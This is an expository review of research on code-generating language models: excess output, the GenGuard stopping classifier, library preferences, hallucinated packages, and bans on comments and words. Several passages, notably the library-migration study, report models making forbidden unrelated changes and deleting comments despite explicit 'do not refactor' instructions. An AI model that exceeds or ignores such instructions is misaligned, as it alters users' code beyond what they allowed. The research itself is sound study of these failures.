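Habits inside a function are harder to distinguish from reasonable choices than extra code after it, which is easy to see and cut. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared correct code from five models with code human programmers had written for the same tasks. They used 230 Python tasks from open-source projects and gave each model ten attempts at every task. After tests and manual checks, 391 of CodeLlama-7B's 2,300 attempts remained.

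Of these, 66.2% differed in style from the human version, the lowest share of the five models. GPT-4 had the highest, at 90.1%.

Wang and colleagues compared the models' code with one programmer's solution to each task, and two programmers would also differ. The result therefore doesn't show that CodeLlama writes like a person only one time in three, or that it writes badly the rest of the time. Annotators wrote new solutions to 42 of the tasks, but only to check the categories of difference, and the study didn't report how often two humans' solutions matched. The models also solved different tasks, which could explain some of the gap between CodeLlama and GPT-4.

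The most common difference was in which functions the code called to do the same job, which appeared in 70.7% of the CodeLlama samples that differed at all. CodeLlama's samples had no inline comments, though they sometimes included TODO notes or commented-out code. GPT-4 added more comments than the human programmers did. Since CodeLlama evidently did not tend to comment every line in this setting, the effect of forbidding comments is a question for newer models.

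Wang and colleagues discarded only 19 distinct samples for superfluous code, out of 1,557 from all five models, whereas Guo and colleagues found excess in nearly everything CodeLlama wrote. The two findings probably don't conflict. If Wang and colleagues' evaluation kept only the requested function, it had already removed any extra functions and tests, leaving only superfluous code inside the function, such as a repeated loop.

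Wang and colleagues also tried asking for better style, but only with DeepSeekCoder-6.7B on 20 tasks it could already solve. They wrote a short request for readable, simple and robust code and a longer one with three concrete rules, such as avoiding too many intermediate variables. They placed each request either before the function or at the end of its docstring.

All four prompts made the code somewhat more robust, and three made it slightly more readable. Only the longer request before the function made it more concise. The placement of the request also had a large effect on correctness. With no request, 67% of attempts were correct, compared with 57.5% (short) or 68.5% (long) when the request came before the function and 37.5% or 39% when it came at the end of the docstring. The DeepSeekCoder-6.7B used here was a base model, so it may have treated the request as part of the description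 of what the function should do. CodeLlama-7B, also a base model, might have reacted in the same way, but the study didn't test these prompts on it.

### Stopping the model from outside

Guo and colleagues' method, CodeFast, aims to reduce excess generation without a better prompt or more training of the model. It adds a small component, GenGuard, that checks after each line whether generation should stop.

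At every token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, its last hidden state, which represents the text so far. The model normally uses this list, *h*, to work out the probabilities of the next token. GenGuard uses the same list to work out just two probabilities:

(p_continue, p_stop) = softmax(h · Wᵀ)

Here *W* is a small table of weights, and softmax converts two scores into probabilities that add up to 1. This is a linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds. It has fewer than 20,000 weights, and training it doesn't change the model's billions of parameters.

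To train GenGuard, the researchers needed code examples with the correct stopping point marked. They had each model answer practice problems and ran a parser over the output. The parser marked the requested function and any functions it called as wanted, and everything after them as excess. The researchers kept only the first line of the excess, because GenGuard should act there. A parser can't find the stopping point in endless comments, so GPT-3.5 chose it in those cases. Human checkers accepted 95.7% of its choices.

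GenGuard predicts at every token whether the model should stop, but generation stops only at the end of a line, and only if most of the predictions in that line were to stop. This vote is needed because GenGuard sometimes makes wrong predictions in the middle of a line. In the Lucas example, it wrongly predicted a stop at the fragment `luc`, halfway through the function's call to itself, and without the vote the program would have broken off there. Removing the vote increased StarCoder's speed-up in Python from 2.59 times to 6.21 times, but lowered its pass@1 from 42.6% to 39.2%.

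With the vote, CodeFast made the five models between 1.34 and 4.52 times as fast across the four languages. The smallest gain was for Phind-CodeLlama in Python, which had the least excess to remove, and the largest was for CodeLlama-7B in Python, which had never stopped by itself. Pass@1 stayed the same in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and language. The exception was CodeLlama-7B in Python, where it fell from 41.2% to 41.0%, a difference of one problem out of 500. On HumanEval problems, which GenGuard was not trained on, the speed-ups ranged from 1.18 to 5.01 times.

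GenGuard works without any change to the prompt because the program running the model stops requesting tokens. An instruction to write one function has to make the end of the text more probable than another `def`, whereas GenGuard leaves those probabilities as they are.

Codex's developers used a list of cut-off strings for the same purpose, but each language needs its own list, and the list can cut off a helper function that the main function needs. GenGuard's training labels counted helpers as wanted code.

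GenGuard identified excess with precision and recall both above 95%. This doesn't quite show that the model's hidden state encodes that the function is complete before the model continues past it. GenGuard classifies the first line of the excess, when the new function's name is already in the text, and detecting that a new function has begun is easier than detecting that the old one is complete. In the Lucas example, GenGuard stopped the model only after the line `def find_fibonacci(n):`.

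The leftover line is an empty function header, and a Python file that ends with one doesn't run, so the researchers must have trimmed the output before testing it. That trimming would also explain why the extra code never lowered pass@1.

GenGuard can only cut the end of an answer, so it can't remove an unneeded import at the top or a comment in the middle. It also requires access to the model's hidden states, which companies that offer a model only as a service don't normally provide. Finally, it applies the same rule to every request. Because its training data treated tests after the function as excess, it would probably cut them even if the user had asked for them.

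## Unneeded imports and the preference for popular libraries

Python imports usually stand at the top of the file, out of GenGuard's reach, and they can be wrong in four ways.

- *An unused import.* The program loads a library and never calls it.
- *A heavy library for a simple job.* The program does use the library, but a line or two of ordinary Python would have been enough.
- *A forbidden import.* The prompt ruled the library out and the program imports it anyway. Of the four, only this is instruction misalignment by definition.
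- *A package that does not exist.* The model invented the name, so the program can't run.

The evidence on unused imports is thin, but it suggests they are uncommon. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) manually checked the imports in 100 Python files that models had written for tasks with fast-changing AI frameworks such as LangChain. They found 11 unused imports, in 9 files, and about seven times as many missing imports (79, in 54 files).

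More has been written about invented packages. *We Have a Package for You!*, by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, describes them as a new threat to software security, since an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent. According to IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025), the researchers collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models did not exist. When the team repeated 500 of the prompts that had produced invented packages ten times each, 43% of the invented names came back every time. The models are old now, so the rates have probably changed.

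An imported name can belong to a real library even if it doesn't match any installable package. In *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) had six models answer 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow. They couldn't find a matching installable package for 4 of the 87 libraries in the answers, but most of the 4 were real packages whose import names differ from their install names.

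### NumPy where the reference solution had none

The best-known evidence on heavy libraries comes from testing which ones models choose when the prompt names none. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) used 525 tasks from BigCodeBench, which was also the source of tasks for the forbidden-tests experiment. They excluded any task whose description mentioned an external library used in its reference solution. Each of eight models answered every task three times, and a script collected the import statements by pattern matching. A task counted towards a library if any of the model's three answers imported it.

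All eight models favoured the same three libraries: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables of data and Matplotlib for charts. The reference solutions used NumPy in 220 tasks and did not use it in 305. The table shows how many tasks of each kind a model imported NumPy for.

| Model | Reference used NumPy (of 220) | Reference did not (of 305) | Second group as share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
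| GPT-4o-mini | 181 | 133 | 42% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 181 | 122 | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 188 | 152 | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 206 | 165 | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 182 | 143 | 44% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 155 | 83 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-LLM | 130 | 76 | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 149 | 94 | 39% |

The study found that the reference solution did not use NumPy in 35–45% of the tasks where a model imported it (last column). For pandas and Matplotlib, GPT-4o-mini's share was about a fifth.

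The comparison doesn't establish Twist and colleagues' claim that NumPy was not required in these cases, because a reference is only one of many working solutions. A program that draws random numbers with NumPy may be just as good as one that uses Python's own `random` module. Likewise, DeepSeek-LLM never imported NumPy in 90 of the 220 tasks where the reference did, but this doesn't show that the reference was wrong.

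The counting rule also makes the habit look stronger. If a model imports NumPy in 20% of its answers to a task, the chance that at least one of three independent answers imports it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The script looked only at import statements, so it couldn't detect whether the code used the libraries it imported.

The largest caveat is that the prompt ended with "Choose, import and use at least one external library". One sample task requires a dictionary of random integers and the mean of each list. Python can do this without an external library, but the model had to use one to follow the prompt, and NumPy is a sensible choice.

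To address this problem, Twist and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder with prompts that made the external library optional or didn't mention libraries at all. These changes hardly reduced the use of popular libraries and sometimes increased it. So the preference is a trained habit rather than a result of the instruction to use an external library, at least in those two models.

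Each model used 32 to 39 distinct libraries, and the reference solutions to the same tasks used 34. The models' narrow range is therefore less surprising than the researchers suggested when they pointed out that more than 7,000 Python libraries had passed 100,000 downloads.

### The mean of a list

Here is a case where the heavy library really is unnecessary. With NumPy:

```python
import numpy as np

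def mean(values):
    return np.mean(values)
```

In plain Python:

```python
def mean(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

Both versions return 4.0 for the list `[2, 3, 7]`. The plain version needs only Python, while the NumPy version also needs a package of tens of megabytes that somebody has to install and update. The NumPy version takes longer to start, and for a short list it also runs more slowly because NumPy first copies the list into an array.

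Ding and Stevens (2026), in *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, measured these drawbacks more generally. With a model's help, they wrote 44 single-file modules that use only the *standard library*, the modules that come with Python. Most were replacements for popular packages. The median replacement took up 31 kilobytes, compared with 700 for the original, and the replacements loaded 2.2 times as fast from a cold start. Together they removed 88 indirect dependencies from 128 separate accounts, each a possible way in for an attacker.

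The project left out NumPy because its value lies in fast compiled code. Replacements for other packages that relied on such code could be much slower. The one for PNG images took 7 to 45 times as long as the original. `np.mean` is the right choice for a million numbers already in an array, or in a program that uses NumPy anyway, but the import line looks the same in programs that don't need NumPy.

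### Choices for whole projects

Twist and colleagues also asked each model 100 times to write the first code for each of five Python projects. For a database project, every model imported SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of its answers. For a web server, 88% of all answers used Flask and 9% used FastAPI, a newer alternative. For the distributed-computing project, Mistral imported NumPy in every answer and Haiku did in 71%. Qwen imported TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, for the database project, which is hard to defend, but only in one answer out of 100.

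They then chose five projects they considered poorly suited to Python, such as a low-latency trading platform, and let the models choose the language. Python was still the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%). No model used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety.

In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the same models to rank the best languages for these projects. The top recommendation matched the model's most-used language in only 7 of the 40 combinations. GPT-4o-mini ranked C++ first and Python fifth for the trading platform, but wrote it in Python all 100 times.

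The gap between the libraries models recommend and the ones they use is smaller than the study suggests. The study measured agreement with a rank correlation, which was statistically significant in only 9 of 40 combinations of model and project. But a rank correlation is a poor measure when a model chooses the same library almost every time. For the database project, all eight models recommended SQLAlchemy first and nearly always used it, yet the correlation was not significant for any of them.

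The language gap was easy to narrow. When the prompt told GPT-4o-mini and Qwen to first list the best languages and then use the list, the language they had earlier ranked first became their most common choice in 8 of 10 cases, up from 3. With that instruction, GPT-4o-mini applied knowledge it already had and wrote the trading platform in C++ every time.

### Rules about particular libraries

None of the preferences described so far broke a rule. Twist and colleagues came closest to banning external libraries with a fourth prompt, "Use only the standard library unless strictly necessary". It clearly reduced external imports in both models, though some remained. The remaining imports aren't necessarily violations, because 216 of the reference solutions used Matplotlib and Python's standard library has no plotting module.

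Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, tested outright bans. In one experiment, Anthropic's Opus model wrote nine programs for each of four tasks. Five of the bans were on modules or libraries, and each came with a replacement.

| Banned | Replacement | Programs that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| `logging` | `print` | 0 of 9 |
| Pydantic's `BaseModel` | a plain dictionary | 0 of 9 |
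| `pathlib` | `os.path` | 0 of 9 |
| `configparser`, `json`, `yaml` | parsing by hand | 0 of 9 |
| `urllib` | a raw socket | 9 of 9 |

The clean results are encouraging but not conclusive. A model that broke a rule a quarter of the time would write nine clean programs in a row about 8% of the time. Every prompt also included the ban, so we don't know how often Opus would have used these modules without it.

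The `urllib` failures are more informative. Opus used a socket for the connection, as the rule suggested, but then imported `urllib.parse`, the part of the package that splits web addresses into pieces. The rule offered no replacement for that job. Tang attributes the import mainly to habit but concedes that the ban may have been too broad. A programmer told to use a socket in place of `urllib` might also think the rule applied only to connections.

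In a larger experiment with several models, Tang found no violations of the ordinary dependency restrictions in 247 programs, but two of roughly 20 programs used Python's `asyncio.Queue` despite a ban. Checking such rules is also error-prone. Of the 67 failures the automatic scorer flagged, 20 were false positives, partly because its list of standard-library modules was incomplete.

The only figure for coding agents covers rules about dependencies and builds as a whole. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in real repositories along with written rules, 49 of which were in this category. Compliance with these rules, averaged over pairings of task and agent, was 72.4%, the highest of ten categories, though the ranking is uncertain with so few rules. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents can often satisfy prohibitions of this kind just by being cautious.

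*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that agents had proposed to public projects, and only 1.3% added a new dependency. An agent that never read a ban on new packages would therefore usually comply with it. The 72.4% compliance rate looks rather low by comparison. The category's build rules may be harder to follow, or they may ban packages that would be useful for the task.

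Compliance with instructions to use a particular library is even harder to measure separately. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) reports more than 70% satisfaction for the category that includes requests such as "using pandas library", but that category also includes requests as easy as "using Python".

None of these experiments compared naming the permitted library with banning the unwanted one for the same library, so they don't show which works better. Tang writes that positive rules appear easier to follow, but the rules differed in content as well as wording. Models also failed to follow one positive rule, to style a web page with CSS Modules and not with the rival Tailwind, in 17 of 21 programs. That test was unfair because the prompt also demanded a single file, and CSS Modules need a second one. A proper comparison would give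 the same task with "use `httpx`", with "do not use `requests`", and with both.

Until someone runs that test, it seems better to name a replacement for every task the banned library would have handled, because Opus went back to `urllib` exactly where it had no named alternative.

### Frequency or a safe default

Twist and colleagues suspect that models prefer popular libraries partly because public code is full of them. This would fit the fact that different models make similar choices and tend not to use newer libraries. Polars, for example, does much the same work as pandas and was gaining stars on GitHub twice as fast, yet no model used it in the benchmark.

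Frequency in public code doesn't fully explain these preferences. When benchmark tasks left the language open, models wrote 90–97% of their answers in Python, more than the researchers would expect if the training data sampled GitHub evenly. They suspect that model developers favour Python when selecting training data or in later training.

Alternatively, a familiar library may be a safe choice when the prompt doesn't specify the environment. Other programmers can read the code, and the library has had years of testing. The third-party libraries that Latendresse and colleagues found in models' answers had a median age of almost eight years. Unfamiliar libraries do carry a risk. Majdoub and colleagues checked 100 files that relied on frameworks that keep changing, and 84 had at least one import error.

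The two explanations lead to different predictions when the standard library is enough. In an unknown environment, the safest import is one that comes with Python, so a preference for safety would explain choosing pandas over Polars, but not NumPy over `sum`. The models also erred towards importing too little, which is evidence against a preference for safety because a missing import can crash a program, while an unused one rarely does any harm.

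Frequency therefore looks like the better explanation for the unnecessary uses of NumPy, whatever share of the mismatches they make up. For choices between two external libraries, the evidence doesn't favor either explanation, and the two are compatible. These libraries became common partly because they were safe to use, so a model that copies programmers' choices will often make a safe choice without weighing the risks.

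Agents working in existing projects show less of this preference. Twist and Zhang found 3,988 different external libraries in the agents' changes, and only 125 of the 7,190 Python changes added an import of NumPy. These figures aren't fairly comparable with results from the 525 benchmark tasks, because the changes came from more than 1,800 repositories in four languages and many were small edits. But they suggest the preference matters most when a model starts from an empty file. In that case, listing the installed libraries in the prompt would remove the uncertainty that makes a popular library look like a safe choice, and any remaining unnecessary use of NumPy would be much better evidence of habit.

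## Comments: what happens when models are told not to write them

Python programs don't need comments to run, so forbidding comments is a cleaner test than forbidding imports of whether a model can drop a habit on request. Pan, Sun and colleagues ran this test on 14 models in *Talking to Itself While Coding*. Most of the models largely or fully complied, but some of those then solved noticeably fewer problems, which suggests that writing comments had helped them.

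### How much models comment by default

Pan and colleagues first measured how much models comment when no rule forbids it. They collected 88 models' answers to LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 competitive-programming problems, and counted the tokens inside comments and docstrings. The benchmark's standard prompt has no rule about comments, although its answer template contains the comment `# YOUR CODE HERE`.

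Models of similar ability differed greatly in how much they commented. Comments made up 0.1% of the tokens from OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, which solved 81.0% of the problems, and 71.4% of the tokens from an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 81.5%. Among the 16 models that solved at least 80%, the share was below 2% for four and above 30% for five.

Individual models also commented about as much on problems they failed as on problems they solved. The typical correlation between comment share and success was −0.05, though one model's correlation had a magnitude of 0.53. So we can infer very little about how good the code is from the amount of commenting.

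### Ten prompts, one of them a ban

For the main test, each of the 14 models answered every problem under ten prompts. One was the standard prompt, and the other nine added a comment policy to it. Some policies set the amount of commenting, from none to several lines before every major block. Other prompts told the model to explain what the code does, or why, or where to put comments. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which amounts to greedy decoding.

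The strictest policy, called "none", begins "Output only the final code, with all comments removed." It then explicitly forbids inline comments, block comments, docstrings and "any explanatory text", so any docstring in the output violates the policy.

The table shows the percentage of code tokens inside comments under the standard prompt and under the ban, and how much the ban changed pass@1, in percentage points.

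| Model | Comments, standard prompt | Comments, ban | Change in pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B-IT | 58.6 | 7.3 | −14.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 39.5 | 0.1 | −6.9 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 39.4 | 9.4 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.7 | 26.6 | −1.5 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 36.3 | 24.6 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.6 | 0.1 | −6.1 |
| Mistral-Small-2603 | 16.9 | 0.3 | −1.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.7 | 1.4 | +3.4 |
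| Seed-Coder-8B | 13.2 | 3.5 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.5 | 6.4 | −1.6 |
| CodeGeeX4-9B | 11.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 11.3 | 0.6 | −1.8 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 1.4 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

Telling models not to write comments cut the average share of comments from 22.7% to 6.3%. Twelve of the 14 models ended below 10%, and Pan and colleagues describe only Qwen3-235B and MiMo as partially compliant. But models that usually write few comments can meet the 10% threshold without changing much. CodeGeeX4 ended below 10% while keeping three fifths of its usual share, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini had almost no comments to remove.

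The policy also banned comments entirely, so compliance should be measured by the proportion of programs without any. The study doesn't report this, but we can estimate it for the most compliant models. Gemini's answers averaged 235 tokens under the ban. If even a short comment takes about five tokens, or 2% of such an answer, an average comment share of 0.1% means that at most about one answer in twenty had a comment. We can't make this estimate for CodeGeeX4, because its 7.1% could come from short comments in nearly every program or long ones in a few.

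Even so, the results are strong evidence that current models can obey a ban on comments in a short task. Gemini, DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama all had a substantial habit of adding comments and almost entirely stopped when told not to. Several of the 14 models are small or inexpensive, and it would be surprising if the strongest models did worse.

Qwen3-235B and MiMo are real exceptions, since each kept about 70% of its usual share of comments under the ban. MiMo's average answer also grew, from 1,119 to 1,628 tokens, because the model more often failed to stop. Some of its remaining comments may therefore resemble CodeLlama's endless ones, but this is a guess.

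Models were also good at adding comments on request. When the policy required several comment lines before each major block, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini rose from 0.6% to 55.8%, and every model but Seed-Coder exceeded 40%. Requiring one particular marker comment is a much smaller demand.

### What the ban cost

Gemma's loss of 14.5 points amounts to about 150 of the 1,055 problems. The losses of Gemma, GPT-5.4-Nano, Gemini and DeepSeek remain statistically significant after correction for the study's 126 comparisons. The other ten models showed no clear change, though the paper's tables are inconsistent on whether GPT-OSS-120B's gain is significant.

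Pan and colleagues point out that the three largest losses fell on models that comment heavily by default, and suggest that these models depend on their own comments. Their data support this even better than they say. Six models spent more than 20% of their tokens on comments under the standard prompt. Four of those gave up most of their comments and lost between 6 and 14.5 points. The other two, Qwen3-235B and MiMo, kept most of their comments and lost nothing significant. None of the eight lighter commenters had a significant loss either. (This is a pattern found after the fact in only 14 models, so it deserves a fresh test.)

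Another possible cause of the losses is the ban on "any explanatory text". A model that usually works through a problem in prose before writing code would have had to stop doing so, and the comment share doesn't count prose outside the code. Shorter answers alone don't explain the losses, because Mistral's answers shrank by 43% with no significant loss.

The policy that allowed one short comment per block helps separate the effect of restricting comments from the effect of restricting prose outside the code, because it doesn't forbid that prose. Gemini and DeepSeek each lost about 5.5 points under it, nearly as much as under the full ban, so their losses probably came from the restriction on comments. GPT-5.4-Nano kept most of its comments under this milder rule and lost only 2.6 points, which was not significant.

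Here, unlike in the forbidden-tests experiment, it is clear that most of the models obeyed, and doing so lowered some of their scores. A user who wants clean code from a model like Gemma would do better to let it write comments and then strip them automatically, which doesn't change what the program does.

### Comments as working text

Leaving out comments could make a model's program worse, even though the computer ignores them, because the model reads its own output as it writes. A comment that describes an approach makes code that follows that approach more likely.

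To test this, Pan and colleagues gave weaker models comments written by stronger ones. Three stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7, solved each problem and began their solutions with a block of comments that explained the method. The researchers kept only those comments and placed them at the start of a weaker model's answer, which the weaker model then continued. The four weaker models were Gemma, Qwen3-8B, Seed-Coder and CodeGeeX4, which made 12 pairings.

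For example, in one problem someone types a word, holding a key down too long at most once, and the program has to count the words they could have meant. For `abbcccc`, the letter groups have lengths 1, 2 and 4. The right method starts from 1 for the word as typed and adds each group's length minus one, which gives 1 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 5. On its own, Qwen3-8B multiplied the lengths, which would give 8. When given a comment from Gemini that stated the sum, it wrote the sum and passed.

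The average changes in pass@1, compared with the same model without inserted comments, were as follows.

- Comments from a correct solution: +17.2 points
- The same comments with their lines in random order: +11.7
- Random text of the same length: −17.9
- Comments written for a different problem: −20.8

Comments from failed solutions made no significant difference. The researchers acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because the stronger models had failed on hard problems that the weaker ones would rarely have solved anyway. So they had a model introduce one error, such as the wrong algorithm name, into each block of correct comments from Gemini. With these altered comments, the gain disappeared. CodeGeeX4, for example, scored 26.4% without comments, 52.3% with the correct ones and 28.4% with the altered ones.

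These results are hard to explain unless the models use what the comments say. Rewording the comments, shortening them or making them sound unsure did not significantly lower scores, but replacing specific steps with vague descriptions lowered two models' scores by 7.0 and 5.3 points. The effect also appeared outside competitive programming. In a test with whole classes in real Java projects, a model succeeded with the correct comments and failed with comments for another task in 75 cases, while the reverse happened in only 9.

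The experiment doesn't show that a model's own comments are as useful. A correct comment from a stronger model comes close to stating the solution. When the four weaker models were prompted to write more or better comments themselves, only Qwen3-8B improved significantly, by 4.4 points, compared with 18.1 from inserted comments. Asking two other models to write a full plan first changed their scores by between −0.6 and +1.9 points, and none of these changes was significant.

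Telling a model not to write comments can make its code worse if it would have worked out an idea in a comment, even though asking for comments can't supply an idea the model doesn't have.

### Why models comment in the first place

Models may add comments for at least three reasons: they copy the commented files they trained on, people or other models reward commented code during training, and comments help them write correct code. More than one of these may be true, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

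#### Copying commented files

The best evidence for copying comes from older models. In *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems*, Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues (2023) gave a later version of Codex 40 introductory problems and collected 100 programs for each. They presented each problem description both as a docstring, between triple quotation marks, and as comment lines.

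When the description was a docstring, 10.9% of the lines Codex wrote were comments. When it was a series of comments, 41.4% were, and the average program grew from 19 lines to 53. The share of correct programs fell from 39.9% to 27.9%. For CodeGen, an open model from the same period, the share of comment lines rose from 37.9% to 79.4%.

Shirafuji and colleagues found that most of the wrong programs in the comment format contained more comments and no attempt at the problem. They attribute this to a run of comment lines having no end mark, unlike a docstring, which ends with closing quotation marks. We should expect a model that continues files to keep writing comments when nothing marks their end.

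Explicitly marking the end of the description was an unreliable way to reduce comments. With markers around the description, CodeGen's share of comment lines fell from 79.4% to 47.2%, but Codex's fell only from 41.4% to 40.4%. The markers also halved the share of problems Codex solved, from 27.9% to 14.0%.

Copying explains the differences between newer models less well. Developers train on much of the same public code, yet comment shares on LiveCodeBench ranged from 0.1% to 71.4%. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and GPT-5.4-Nano, had shares of 0.6% and 39.4%. Pretraining may give all models the ability and some tendency to comment, but developers' later choices must account for much of how much each one comments.

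In a 2023 study by Shirafuji and colleagues, comments made up 1.0% of the lines ChatGPT wrote, compared with 2.5% in human solutions to the same problems. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to output only code "without any explanations in natural language". They meant this to prevent text outside the code, but they suspect it also suppressed comments.

#### Ratings that reward commented code

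It is plausible that people or model judges prefer commented code, but the evidence is indirect and partly points the other way.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 model judges with developers who had chosen between two pieces of code. Another model scored each pair on qualities such as clarity and robustness, and the researchers estimated how much weight the developers and each judge gave each one. In chat, the judges gave more weight to explanation than the developers did. Training on these judges' ratings would therefore push a model towards explaining more than developers want.

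However, explanation in a chat includes the text around the code, so this doesn't measure comments. When the task was to complete or edit code in a file, the judges gave less weight to explicit, clear code than developers did. In one editing example, the developer preferred the version with more comments and the judge chose the one with fewer.

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* removed all comments from human-written programs, some correct and some incorrect, and then added a single comment at the top. The comment "correct code" raised the share of correct Python programs that GPT-4o accepted from 84.7% to 92.2%, and the share of incorrect ones from 36.9% to 49.0%. A comment suggesting that an expert had written the code made little difference, and one suggesting a beginner had written it made GPT-4o stricter. GPT-4o therefore reacted to what the comment claimed. If the mere presence of a comment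 raised acceptance, all three comments should have raised it.

A third experiment tested models trained to pick the better of two programs. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) reports that two such models picked the correct program less often when the code still had its comments. Accuracy fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for one model and from 59.5% to 53.3% for the other; guessing would give 50%. The authors suspect that good-looking comments made faulty code more attractive. That could be right, but lower accuracy doesn't show that the models favoured the program with more comments.

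None of these experiments tests whether a judge prefers a correct program with ordinary comments to the same program without them. That test would be easy to run and more informative than the present evidence.

#### Usefulness to the model

The losses under the ban are direct evidence that some models benefit from their comments. They also suggest how training could produce the habit unintentionally. If comments help a model reach a correct solution, a reward for passing tests will favour answers that contain them.

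Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024) found in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* that incorrect programs tended to have more comments than correct ones. They suggest that training files may have more comments where the problem is complex, or that models may explain more when they are unsure. In either case, hard problems could lead to both more comments and more mistakes, so the result doesn't show that comments are harmful. The pattern mostly disappears in the newer LiveCodeBench data.

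If models use comments to work things out, a model that can reason at length before it answers should need fewer of them. One comparison fits this prediction. In a public leaderboard submission, Qwen3-235B solved 80.4% of the problems with 13.5% of its tokens in comments. In Pan and colleagues' run, a model of the same name solved 59.8% with 37.7% in comments. The leaderboard run probably allowed long reasoning first, while their run capped output at 4,096 tokens. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before it answers, had the highest comment share of the leading models, so prior reasoning can't fully explain how much models comment.

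For the four models that lost points, the best-supported explanation is that comments help them write code. For older models like Codex, it is copying. For a model such as Mistral, which dropped its comments with no clear loss in score, the habit looks more like convention, whether it came from training files or from ratings. A ban does no harm when commenting is only a convention, and further training could easily remove the habit. But if a model relies on its comments, training on test results will tend to bring them back unless the model has somewhere else to reason.

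### Comments deleted against instructions

Models sometimes break instructions in the opposite way, by deleting comments they should have kept. Islam, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs for Library Migration*, had Llama 3.1, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o rewrite Python files to replace one library with another. They used 314 library changes that developers had already made in real projects.

Islam and colleagues told the models to make no changes unrelated to the migration, adding, "Do not refactor. Do not reformat. Do not optimize. Do not change coding style." The models nevertheless removed comments and docstrings that were still relevant after the migration. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

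Their figures for other unrelated changes roughly indicate how well the models followed the rule. GPT-4o made every required change in 234 migrations, but in 55 of these (24%) it also made unrelated changes that could affect the program's behaviour. The rates for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 were 26% and 25%. One such change replaced a general error handler with a narrower one, which might miss errors that the original caught. The count excludes harmless refactoring, which the prompt also forbade, and presumably excludes deleted comments, so the models probably broke the rule more often than these rates show.

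These models date from 2024, and the rates may well have improved since, but the direction of the error is still informative. On LiveCodeBench, versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from the same summer used more than a fifth of their tokens for unrequested comments. A tendency to add comments can't explain why models also delete them from other people's files. It seems more likely that a model rewriting a file tends to produce the version it would have written itself, with its own comments or none.

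The task made such drift easy because the models had to reproduce each file in full, including comments they might not have written themselves. Islam and colleagues suspect that Llama, which also dropped whole pieces of code, shortened its output to fit its limit, and that limit could have affected comments too. With a tool that lets the model change only selected lines, the other comments would stay in place whether or not the model followed the instruction.

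## Why naming a forbidden word can make a model use it

Most of the models in Pan and colleagues' experiment obeyed the ban on comments, but Qwen3-235B and MiMo still wrote many of their usual comments. One explanation for such failures is that a ban has to name what it forbids, and naming it makes the model more likely to produce it. People told not to think of a white bear have a similar problem. The most detailed test of this idea in a language model supports it for about a quarter of failures.

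### One-word answers with a ban

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave the open instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each call for one particular word. Some were idioms ("A bird in the hand is worth two in the ___"), and others drew on facts, everyday knowledge or invented scenes. The model answered each prompt in one word, with and without an added instruction such as "Do not use the word 'bush' in your answer." After publishing a first version in January 2026, Rana found errors in the code and reran every experiment. The corrected results support a weaker claim.

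Rana calls the probability of the forbidden word without the ban its *semantic pressure*, P₀. Because the same word can appear with different capitals, or with a space in front, P₀ is a sum over these forms:

P₀ = Σ P(form) × P(the word ends there)

The second factor excludes longer words, such as "Parisian" when the forbidden word is "Paris". If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80 and "paris" 0.05, and nearly always ends the word there, P₀ is about 0.85. P₁ is the same probability with the ban in the prompt. In terms of log-odds, the ban shifts the model from the starting point given by P₀.

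Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the ban, 40,000 in all, and counted those that contained the forbidden word.

| Probability without the ban (P₀) | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 43.9% |

A logistic curve fitted to these results has a slope of 2.76, which means the odds of a violation are about 16 times as high for a word the model would certainly have said as for one it would never have said. Individual prompts vary widely around the curve.

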